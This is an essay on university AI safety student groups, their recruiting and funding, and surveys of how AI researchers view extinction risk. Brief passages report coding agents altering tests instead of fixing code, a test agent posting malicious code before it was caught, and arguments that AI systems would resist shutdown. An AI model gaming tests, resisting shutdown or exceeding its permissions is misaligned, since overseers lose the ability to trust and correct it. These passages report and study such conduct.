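A high dropout rate is less of a problem if the course is mainly a way to find future members. Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20% of Georgia Tech's fellows became engaged members, but that more than 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had taken the fellowship. Fellows who leave after the course still learn something from it.

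### One-to-one meetings

The Georgia Tech organisers think one-to-one meetings are probably the tool other groups neglect most. A student deciding whether to change careers has their own doubts, such as whether the field will pay enough or whether the argument about AI makes sense. A lecture can't address these, but in a conversation an organiser can ask about them and suggest a next step. The group's leaders hold about four one-to-one meetings a week with new people, or about 60 over a 15-week term. They accepted 89 people in the spring, so they have to choose whom to meet.

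They give three examples of meetings that worked. In one, an organiser had dinner with a student, Parv, and within about a week had recruited him to help run the group. Parv later completed Astra, a fellowship in AI safety, and became chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In another, two organisers met a doctoral student, Glenn Matlin, to hear about his research. They kept talking, and Matlin went on to MATS, a selective research mentoring programme, and is starting a new organisation. These are the group's "major success stories", chosen from what must be more than a hundred meetings, so they don't show how often a meeting changes anything.

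Ishan Khire became involved more gradually. Khire joined as a first-year computer science student, attended one general meeting and then took the fellowship, according to Georgia Tech's news service. Through contacts from the group, Khire went on to do research with a computing professor on predicting protein structure. This was useful research experience, although the topic has little to do with AI existential risk. Khire has since co-written the group's retrospective.

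### Projects and workshops

Many students struggle to find a next step after the fellowship. They know the arguments but usually aren't qualified for a programme like MATS, and few professors work on AI safety and could supervise them. Georgia Tech's organisers tried several ways to help these students progress, but most of the attempts failed.

One student group ran self-study cohorts using the ARENA curriculum, a demanding course of programming exercises for future alignment researchers. Participants worked through it together and could ask for help. About 40 people joined, two of whom still work with the group. The organisers concluded that students won't get through such a hard curriculum without regular contact with a teacher. A group in British Columbia ran a course on the same material for 15 people, who met for four hours a week with dinner and a doctoral student to help them. Few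 dropped out, but most got only halfway through the first chapter.

Georgia Tech's organisers also sorted fellows into research teams, gave them ideas and supervised them. They expect two of the six projects to produce something publishable, and both took far longer than they had hoped. Participants and supervisors both said they had too little time. People could also easily sign up for a project and then do very little, so the offer didn't identify the most committed ones. In a third attempt, fellows chose possible mentors from SPAR, a large research training programme, and spent a week or two developing project ideas. The organisers offered to help them contact mentors, but no fellow pursued a project independently afterwards.

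The organisers wonder whether this problem is worth solving, since anyone who goes into research will eventually have to take the initiative. They are partly right, but a badly designed programme also loses people who would have done well in a better one, and outsiders can't tell the two kinds of loss apart. The Harvard and MIT organisers took the second kind more seriously. One of them advised a new group without experienced mentors to avoid research projects altogether, because a frustrating project could put students off AI safety.

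Organisers elsewhere are divided too. The 2024 vote was only 7 to 5 in favour of research projects as a good activity after an introductory course. An organiser at the University of Chicago thinks giving inexperienced students their first research project is one of the most valuable things the group there does, and could get them their first AI safety job about a year sooner. Georgia Tech's organisers replied that they would rather save these projects for their best people.

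Georgia Tech's group has replaced the self-study cohorts with single-topic workshops of two to three hours, which take organisers much less time. A workshop on AI security attracted 22 fellows. Other groups have kept the long courses but moved them out of term. MIT's group helps run a bootcamp with paid teaching assistants, and *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) advertises a free, full-time course of about two weeks in Oxford, with accommodation for people from elsewhere.

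### Outside programmes and jobs

Outside research programmes offer things a student club usually can't, such as an experienced mentor and enough money to work full-time for several weeks. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which works closely with the Harvard and MIT groups, pays its spring fellows $8,000 for ten weeks and gives them housing and weekday meals. SPAR, run by the nonprofit Kairos, pairs less experienced people with research mentors. A good project in one of these programmes can help a student get into a more selective one or find a job.

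In 2025-26, some members of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative joined research programmes such as MATS and Astra, while others went to METR, Meta's alignment team, the Georgia House of Representatives or the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The total of more than 15 includes both short fellowships and full-time jobs, and the organisers don't say how many there were of each. Dividing it by the 169 people the group accepted that year would not give a success rate, because some of the people who found positions had joined earlier. It is harder to tell how many of them would have found such work without the group.

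### A few committed people

After this year, the top advice from Georgia Tech's organisers was to build a group around "exceptional people". They recommend looking for promising students during the fellowship, then giving them most of the experienced organisers' time, sending them to workshops and telling them about opportunities. They look for people who have done something impressive in their own field, keep their commitments and change their plans when the evidence changes.

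Their main evidence is that almost everyone in the group who completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in AI safety, showed an interest early on. This fits their conclusion, but some of those members may have succeeded because organisers give more help to people who seem keen, and others may have been so determined that they needed very little help. The better argument is that a few volunteers with degrees to finish don't have time to mentor 170 people, and a career change usually takes repeated conversations.

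A group that spends its evenings on a dozen promising members does less to raise awareness, and most of the campus will be left to learn about AI risk from the news. A student who leaves the fellowship after three weeks may still understand why some people expect an AI system to resist correction, and may explain it to a flatmate, but an organiser who counts future researchers would see that student as a loss. In 2025 the same group suggested that organisers ask what percentage of their campus had heard of them. It also planned to advertise less to undergraduates and rely more on its reputation to attract them.

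Many other organisers accept this trade-off. Those in the 2024 vote unanimously supported selective membership, some members-only events and the removal of inactive members. At MIT, people who want to join after the fellowship complete another application, which takes about an hour. Members get an office they can use at any time, computing resources and small discussions with visiting researchers.

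### Different ways to attract students

The Harvard and MIT groups grew quickly in 2022 by presenting alignment as a set of interesting technical problems that were also very important. They advertised to advanced computer science and mathematics classes and asked well-connected students to message their friends. More than 230 people applied. The pitch probably explains only part of this growth. Harvard's group had started after a semester of outreach about existential risk, during which organisers gave out copies of *The Precipice*, a book on the subject, so its first members included people who were already worried.

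Students can also enjoy the technical problems without accepting the argument that they are urgent. An organiser at the University of Southern California told the Harvard and MIT groups that members there had liked the programming assignments, but that many still weren't convinced AI posed an existential risk this century. Georgia Tech's group is now changing its course to spend more time on the reasons for AI safety and less on technical papers. In 2022, the Harvard and MIT groups planned the opposite change. Their fellows' favourite topic was research into the inner workings of AI models, which came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had left. No published results support either change, and students at the three universities may want different things.

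Oxford's group began in January 2022 inside a general AI society. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* reports that working within this society reached many more technical students than events for people interested in effective altruism. Nine talks each drew between 24 and 73 people, and on average 69% of them had a STEM background. Another 65 people signed up for the reading course. The founders later said that they no longer endorsed parts of this account and that their objectives had changed considerably. They had also noticed that recruiting only people interested in AI narrowed the range of views in the group.

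A later leader at Oxford tried to widen the group's appeal to include philosophers, economists and other social scientists. As a result, the group provided a mediocre service to many audiences instead of an excellent one to a single audience. In summer 2024 the team left the AI society to form an independent organisation, which supports both technical and policy work, according to OAISI's *About*.

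Yale has separate student groups for AI safety and AI policy. Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* (2025) reports that Yale Artificial Intelligence Alignment admitted 25 students that autumn to an eight-week course on safety and catastrophic risk. The Yale Artificial Intelligence Policy Initiative admitted more than 40 to a six-week course on AI policy, designed especially for students without technical backgrounds. Having separate groups lets each choose readings that suit its members. But the policy group's stated mission is to improve students' understanding of AI policy, so an advocate can't assume that all of its fellows have studied the case for existential risk.

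The founder of the AI Policy Accelerator, a policy group at George Washington University, was worried about human extinction but welcomed students with any view of AI, hoping that some would come to care about existential risk as they learned more. After the group started in January 2026, about 50 students came to at least one event and about a dozen came regularly. The group also ran an eight-week course in which each student was meant to write a policy paper. Five of the 12 who signed up finished, and most of their papers were on subjects such as deepfakes and mental health chatbots.

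The founder thought those subjects largely missed the point and would focus much more on superintelligence and existential risk next time. The founder also thought a reading group would have been a better use of time than the writing course. The group's broad welcome therefore attracted students but did little to spread the advocates' central argument. The students seemed happy, rating the group 8.7 out of 10 on average, although people who had tried it and left probably did not answer the survey.

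### When the leaders graduate

The George Washington founder spent about 15 hours a week on the group, more than on any single class, and graduated at the end of its first semester. Two other main organisers left at the same time. This is a common problem because most student leaders graduate after only a year or two in charge. They often take the group's contacts, passwords and working knowledge with them.

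Recruiting students for their interest in research can make it harder to find new leaders. Oxford's group set out to attract technical students who were interested in research, and it succeeded. When it needed a new leader, it had plenty of clever members who thought research was more exciting and prestigious than organising tasks such as booking rooms. The person who took over was already busy and didn't much want the job, but felt that nobody else would do it. Organisers who get jobs in AI safety also have less time to run a group. A commenter on *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* regretted much of the time they spent starting a group in college, and thought that working directly on AI safety had done more good.

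Groups usually prepare for leaders graduating by looking for successors early. *Student Groups Should Prioritize Succession Planning* advises leaders to move into an advisory role by their last semester, so that they are still available when something goes wrong. Georgia Tech's group gives prospective organisers a two-week trial to see whether they answer messages and finish dull tasks. It then pairs each new organiser with an experienced one for regular meetings. Its leaders also write guides to recurring jobs and keep a directory of contacts.

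Groups that don't find new leaders can disappear. The University of Southern California had a group in 2022, but in July 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring* listed it among universities without one. The Initiative, which looks for students willing to start groups, found them at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. A founder has to become "the AI safety person" on campus, often alone, and the students best suited to the job tend to be busy already. Persuading a current member to take over is usually much easier than finding someone to restart a group.

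## Who pays for student groups, and does it matter?

Student AI safety groups get most of their outside support from one nonprofit, Kairos, which has $50 million from one charitable funder, Coefficient Giving. The money has helped start groups that might not otherwise exist, and it gives a few people a lot of influence over them. Some scientists who never needed this money also fear human extinction, so the funding doesn't explain their concern.

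### Paying students to organise

In 2022 Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, began paying people to run university groups on effective altruism, AI safety and related subjects. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started the organization, and it has allocated more than $4 billion since 2014, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

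Bergal and Zabel, who worked on the programme, argued that a group about AI could attract students who would never be drawn to effective altruism, because people don't need any special philosophy to want to prevent human extinction. They also expected pay to look less odd in an AI group, since people associate the subject with well-paid technology jobs. By August 2022 they had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers they had assessed.

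Open Philanthropy offered American undergraduates a full-time rate of $45,000 to $80,000 a year, prorated for part-time work. A student who organised for ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year would have earned roughly $6,500 to $11,500. Groups could also apply for expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* puts the total for 2022 to 2025 at about $7.6 million across more than 100 universities. That total includes effective altruism groups as well as AI safety groups.

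In 2024 Open Philanthropy decided to stop paying undergraduates to run student groups, though it kept paying graduate students and covering groups' expenses. Its survey had found that pay made organisers work more, but not enormously more. Few other student clubs paid their leaders, and Open Philanthropy's staff thought organisers who already had unusual ideas to explain shouldn't have to defend their wages too.

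One reader objected that students who needed a part-time job could no longer afford to organise. Another thought the new policy would be harder to defend than the wages, because a club that teaches people to spend money where it does the most good would have to explain why its funder had given up a good use of money for the sake of appearances.

### Kairos takes over

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed most of its funding for AI safety groups to Kairos, which already advised organisers and could give them more active help. Funding for effective altruism groups had already moved to a different charity.

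Kairos supports organisers through its Pathfinder Fellowship. It gives each group $500 to start, then longer-term funding based on a budget the organisers draft with a mentor. Groups that aren't legal entities get a card with a spending limit, which keeps the money out of students' own bank accounts. Some graduate students also get a stipend. Topaz, a co-director of Kairos, wrote that fellows need a strong interest in AI safety and enough knowledge to "explain core AI risk concerns to a beginner".

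In autumn 2025, Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. By September 2026 the programme was supporting more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 in its early days. The number of groups is less clear. In late 2025, Kairos said the worldwide network had grown from a few dozen to nearly 100 groups. It gave the same figure a year later, so either growth had slowed or the figure was out of date.

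In January 2026, Kairos had only three employees and preferred programmes that cost little for each extra participant. It changed its strategy in February, when it started hiring and took on more kinds of work, including in-person workshops and a residency for "generalists", people who can run projects and organisations. It thinks the field now has a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. By September it had 12 staff and the $50 million, which is meant to last two years.

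It also became keener on students. Kairos (2026) once expected its most promising participants to take one to three years to do useful work on AI safety, and now estimates five to nine months. For Pathfinder, "most promising" means roughly the top 30% in Kairos's own judgement, so the estimate is weak evidence about ordinary members of student groups.

About a fifth of the new money is for university groups. Kairos' *Head of Groups*, a job advertisement, puts this at $9.5 million over two years. Divided equally among 100 groups, that would be $47,500 a year each. In 2025, before the handover, groups commonly asked Open Philanthropy for $2,000 to $10,000 a year. Much of the increase probably won't go to existing groups' budgets, because Kairos is also considering full-time regional organisers, residencies and new groups at universities that lack one.

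### The charge against the donors

Critics say a few rich people linked to effective altruism used their money to make students worry about a speculative danger instead of the harms AI already causes. The best-known version of this criticism is a Washington Post article, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). It described wealthy technology philanthropists recruiting "an army of elite college students" and reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to fight rogue AI.

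The article also reported that undergraduate leaders received as much as $80,000 a year, but didn't explain that part-timers got only a fraction of this. The programme eventually paid $7.6 million, which is less than 2% of half a billion. Student organisers were therefore a small part of the spending, but still a cheap way to bring the subject to many campuses.

Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on AI ethics, told the Post that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other ethicists complained that the movement drew attention away from racist mortgage algorithms and AI models that use artists' work without paying them.

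The Post's account of Stanford raises a different problem. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded its AI safety group, had planned to recruit students and "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect the group's reputation. This may have been prudent for a small club with an unpopular idea, but it meant approaching students, who were less able than professors to spot a bad argument. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who co-taught a class on human extinction, thought the movement's online forums had become an "alternate universe" that cut academics out.

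Other critics think the same donors influenced the evidence. AI Impacts, a research organisation that has received money from Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist funders, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Half of those who answered put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. This figure is useful for persuading students that the worry is respectable.

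Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several researchers who distrust the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because many questions seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some were based on the assumption that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey never specified how extinction would happen.

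Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about this. She also pointed out that she had written a detailed case against expecting extinction. The criticism of the questions is stronger than the criticism of the funding, because anyone can read the questions and judge whether they are loaded, regardless of who paid for the survey.

The donors may also have a financial interest. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time of the Post's article, was married to one of Anthropic's founders. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse AI safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, though these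 groups' backers also have money at stake.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, has nearly the opposite worry, that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies". A reader of Kairos's funding announcement asked how it would avoid training people who help those companies move faster. If a shortage of safety researchers is holding a company back, supplying more could speed it up. An organiser who knows Kairos's programmes replied that the programmes help people judge whether to work at AI companies at all, and also support careers in policy.

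Few people decide where the money goes. Coefficient Giving reports in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and that most of that money depends on "a tiny number" of advisers. If those advisers are wrong about what students should read or where they should work, there may be few other funders to correct them.

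### Pressure to agree

Effective altruists have criticised their own recruiting too. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* argues that some student groups drove away excellent people by trying to engage as many newcomers as possible. Organisers can count new members much more easily than they can measure whether those members are reasoning well.

A former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group described becoming convinced that AI safety was the most important cause. Three months after getting involved, the student flew to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat, where almost everyone held that view. The student knew too little to argue, had no time to look up counterarguments, and went home persuaded. It took the student several months to notice how little of that conviction came from examining the arguments.

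As president, the student then ran an introductory course and asked five participants what they thought the world's most pressing problem was. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. The student encouraged those two to apply for conferences and workshops without asking for their reasons, and didn't follow up with the other three.

This is one student's account, and the student suspected that it overstated course leaders' influence, since people who stay tend to have held similar views already. The head of university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that now funds such groups, replied that its staff shared many of these worries. They most often declined to support a group because its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments. The head also defended retreats as a rare chance for students to think about large questions,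 but advised students to keep other friends who would challenge them.

Students who join an AI safety group at least know from the start what it is about, but its organisers still have a reason to reward agreement if they judge their success by how many members change careers. Kairos now sees more people dropping out of university to work on AI safety, and mentions this as one reason its programmes are producing results sooner. Dropping out could be sensible for someone who has examined the argument for AI existential risk carefully and expects very powerful AI within a few years, but it could be a serious mistake for someone who first found the argument convincing at a weekend retreat.

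### How far the replies go

Organisers can point out that they publish what they teach. MIT's group, for instance, puts its syllabus online, where a sceptical professor can check it and object to what is missing. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects secret indoctrination, but a public reading list can still be one-sided. Many groups also started from Richard Ngo's curriculum, so one person's choice of readings reached students on many campuses.

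Many members come for their own reasons, such as the programming at the University of Southern California or an interest in AI policy at George Washington University. Ordinary members get a free dinner but no salary, so it is hard to argue that anyone bought their opinions.

But the donors did influence which clubs students could join. An organiser at Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, told Pathfinder that without the programme "I believe the group wouldn't even exist!" Kairos picked that quotation for its website, so it may not be typical. Still, a student who wants to start a club about biased hiring software has no equivalent of Kairos to fund it.

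AI safety has also not entirely separated from effective altruism. Pathfinder accepts only groups focused on AI safety or policy, but *Pathfinder Fellowship*, an effective altruism website's listing for the late-2025 round, included "Direct/increased engagement with EA" among the benefits. A listing for the July 2026 round did not include this.

The best reply to the claim that donors invented the concern is that eminent scientists hold it independently. Geoffrey Hinton was already one of the most famous people in AI when he left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, and he didn't need a grant from Moskovitz to be heard. Fortune (2026) counted at least four times since 2023 that people more senior than Jacob Coxon had given versions of his warning.

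Coxon and Evan Hubinger are weaker examples of independence, since both worked for a company in which these donors had invested. Coefficient Giving also funds academics, including two Canadian professors who received $412,500 for work on AI safety. A critic therefore has to check each scientist's ties separately. Independence shows that the worry can arise without the donors' money, but not that the scientists are right.

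None of these replies addresses the complaint about present harms. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told the Post that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but that it had the same root cause as the larger dangers, AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. This is only partly right, because a mortgage model can discriminate even when it predicts defaults from past data exactly as the lender designed it to.

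Levine also argued that the larger dangers hadn't been getting enough attention. That reason was stronger when few people had heard of these dangers than it is now, when 73% of Americans are at least somewhat concerned. An advocate could reply that being concerned about a problem is different from working on it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle the complaint, which is partly about money and students' time. The donors may not have taken much money from research on bias, which they might never have funded anyway, but they did compete for the same students' time.

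### AI companies on campus

AI companies also pay students to run campus activities. OpenAI's Student Collective is recruiting undergraduate "Campus Leads" in eight countries for the 2026-27 academic year. They work in pairs for four to six hours a week. Each semester they hold four workshops and a showcase, as well as a weekly session where students build projects. They get a cash stipend, a ChatGPT subscription, credits for OpenAI's coding tool and money for events.

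| | Pathfinder Fellowship | OpenAI Student Collective |
|---|---|---|
| Pays undergraduate leaders | No | Yes |
| Pays for events | Yes | Yes |
| Attitude it asks for | Strong interest in AI safety | Love of "ChatGPT, Codex, and OpenAI tools" |
| What the payer hopes to gain | More people working on AI risk | More users and a better reputation |

OpenAI is open about its motive in *Technical Community Lead, Campus Leaders*, an advertisement for a job in its communications department, which explains that users' stories "shape our reputation and encourage others to try our products". The person hired will build relationships with student leaders at a few campuses that strongly influence how people understand new technology. Campus Leads can join other student clubs, but they can't be ambassadors for another AI company.

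A fair test of independence would apply the same questions to both programmes: who pays, what the payer gains, and whether a student can keep the money after disagreeing in public. OpenAI does worse on the last question because loving the product is a condition of the job. Pathfinder doesn't formally require anyone to believe that extinction is likely, but in 2022 Bergal and Zabel wrote that they preferred organisers who were emotionally committed to their goals, so a sceptic might reasonably doubt how welcome dissent would be.

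Pathfinder may do worse on openness. Everyone at an OpenAI workshop can tell who is behind it, while a first-year eating dinner at an AI safety group may never have heard of Coefficient Giving. The group could fix that by naming its funders on its website.

The Post could not have compared the two programmes in 2023, because OpenAI recruited these students three years later. Some critics look at both sides. In the 2026 Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit promoting fairness and accountability in AI, said that money going to the opposing camps had polarised the field while AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. In *More collegiate FOMO*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) criticised the hype in universities' own announcements about AI. Others are more selective. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames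 a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology, and recently launched his own political fund to support the industry.

Universities have their own reasons to be lenient with AI companies. OpenAI sells products to universities, which it advertises in *AI built for campuses that shape what's next*, and Indiana University promises "Exclusive OpenAI Training" to students who join its AI ambassador programme. An administrator who asks an AI safety group to declare its funding should ask the Campus Leads to do the same, and should publish the university's contracts with AI companies.

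## What persuades AI researchers, and what puts them off?

AI researchers respond best to a technical explanation from someone who knows their field. Many lose interest when the speaker opens with human extinction or argues like a philosopher. Most already accept that catastrophic risk deserves some concern, but even those who come to see it as very serious rarely change what they work on.

### What researchers already think

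People who argue that AI researchers take extinction seriously usually cite the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. Critics attacked the survey's questions and funding. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, all of which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
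|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

On the first version, the mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates. An advocate who says the average researcher puts the risk at 16% gives a poor picture of the typical researcher, since at least half answered 5% or less.

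People who got the second version gave higher estimates on average, even though extinction from losing control of AI is only one kind of extinction from AI and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the two means less than 1% of the time. Many researchers probably have no settled figure in mind and work one out from the wording of the question. In a related study, college graduates' answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on the framing.

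Self-selection is a less serious problem than critics suppose. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisation wrote to about 20,000 authors, described the topic only as the future of AI progress and paid people to respond. About 15% took part. The median estimate was also 5% among those who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, so that figure can't have come just from worried enthusiasts. But this also suggests that some people use 5% to mean "unlikely, though I can't rule it out".

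Outsiders may take AI researchers' risk estimates more literally than the researchers do. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug.

Advocates tend to give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. An advocate can therefore expect a typical researcher to accept that the danger is possible but think it several times less likely than the advocate does.

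### Why so few name extinction first

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London survey from June and July 2024 that asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Of 3,718 answers, only 3.4% were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

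A researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and still give one of these other answers. People often worry more about harm they can already see and picture clearly, such as fraud committed with AI's help. The researcher may also think that extinction is many decades away, or that somebody else is dealing with it.

The AI Impacts survey results show a similar pattern. After reading a summary of the alignment problem, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

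The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They used about 50 categories, so even the largest contained only about a tenth of the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%, and merging it with existential risk would give up to 7.4%, about the same as jobs. A fear that terrorists would use AI to design a virus would probably have been counted under malicious use rather than existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, makes a similar point about alignment in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and cautions that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

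O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers for a probability, which they think hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%. The UCL team reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed answers from 4.3% of the 99,516 people it emailed.

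Neither team is neutral. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues call such risks speculative and want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. Their results are still compatible. Many researchers give extinction a probability that would be alarming in any other field, but very few treat it as their main concern.

AI researchers' support for slowing AI has probably grown since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The two surveys used different questions, though, and some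 researchers may want to slow AI because of cyberattacks or unemployment rather than existential risk. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, which should allow a better comparison, but its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon".

### Are sceptics just unfamiliar with the argument?

Advocates often suspect that sceptical researchers have never properly heard the case for AI existential risk. Severin Field (2025) found some support for this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to pursue certain other goals, such as staying switched on.

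People who knew AI safety vocabulary tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which may be true, but the evidence is weak. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the jargon and chose their jobs because they were worried. Only about 25 people in the sample were familiar with scalable oversight, so a few safety researchers could account for much of the difference. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. And researchers can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that advanced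 AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

The survey also found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both. An advocate who treats these people as opponents will waste time arguing that the risk deserves attention, which they already accept, when the disagreement is about its size.

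Field also gave each participant one of four short texts at random, and asked about their beliefs before and after. One was by Stuart Russell, the textbook author, another was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a third was an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Participants liked Russell's best, but no text clearly changed what they believed. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, and comparing such small groups would probably miss differences smaller than about one point on the five-point scale. Five minutes of reading probably won't convert many experts, though a long conversation might do more.

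### The 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers about AI risk. Gates selected 92 of them from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates later founded Arkose, an organisation that talks to researchers about AI risk.

Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers find it hard to turn such instructions into mathematics that a system can optimise, and might still find it hard when the system is running a company. The second argument was that highly intelligent systems would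 have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them.

The researchers were split on both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the first, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both in the same conversation. Some were presumably working out their view as they talked, which a survey that allowed only one answer would not show.

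Gates then asked some of them whether they might work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. The share among all 97 was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never come, so as not to annoy them. Nearly all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested mostly felt it was not their problem to solve, or wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems.

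Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to take a new action at work. An unusually high 95% of participants had replied to Gates's messages, so few people who disliked the interview could have been missing from the results. The follow-up also took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which would have made it much harder to tell what had changed participants' minds.

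But the researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who had interviewed them, and Gates had no comparison group. "New action" could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a project. The 15% is more informative than the 51%, since it is easier to remember an action than to judge what caused a belief. At that rate, an advocate would need about seven long conversations for each researcher who did anything differently.

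The sample included 38 doctoral students but only three full professors, and the median age was about 30. Heads of laboratories may therefore respond differently.

### How the objections have aged

The interviewees' objections are a good guide to what an advocate will hear, but AI has changed a great deal since they made them.

In 2022, about a fifth of the researchers thought AGI would never happen, usually because they couldn't see how the methods of the time would lead to it. Most others expected it eventually, but only a third of those thought it might happen within 50 years. Whether people believed in AGI strongly affected how they responded to the rest of the argument. In the UCL survey too, 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

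This objection is now much weaker. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that AI's abilities will then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. Employees have an interest in making their work sound important, but these employees were asking governments to develop ways of slowing that work down, so marketing is an unlikely motive. A researcher can still doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. In an earlier survey of 475 members of the main American association for AI research, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought that scaling up those methods was unlikely to do so.

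Many interviewees trusted designers to choose objectives that would not cause trouble. That view is harder to defend now that coding agents sometimes alter the tests instead of fixing the program, which nobody chose as an objective. Others expected testing and human oversight to catch problems before they did harm. The record of such checks is mixed. People caught the UK AI Security Institute's test agent, but only after it had posted its malicious code publicly.

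A common reason for not getting involved was the belief that other people had the problem under control, or that engineers would solve it in the normal course of their work. The simplest reply is Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Gates's team also suggested telling researchers how much smaller the safety community was than the community building AI.

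Newer systems have done little to settle other objections. Some interviewees pointed out that people have alignment problems too, and society survives them. Others thought that alignment did not need to be perfect. Advocates reply that other people can restrain one person with bad aims, but could not restrain a system more capable than they are. This is an argument about power, and benchmark results won't settle it for a researcher who doubts it. Seventeen interviewees were more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI having the wrong goals, a worry that has grown stronger as AI has become more capable. Advocates who want to discuss loss of control have to explain how it differs from misuse.

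### What researchers like to read

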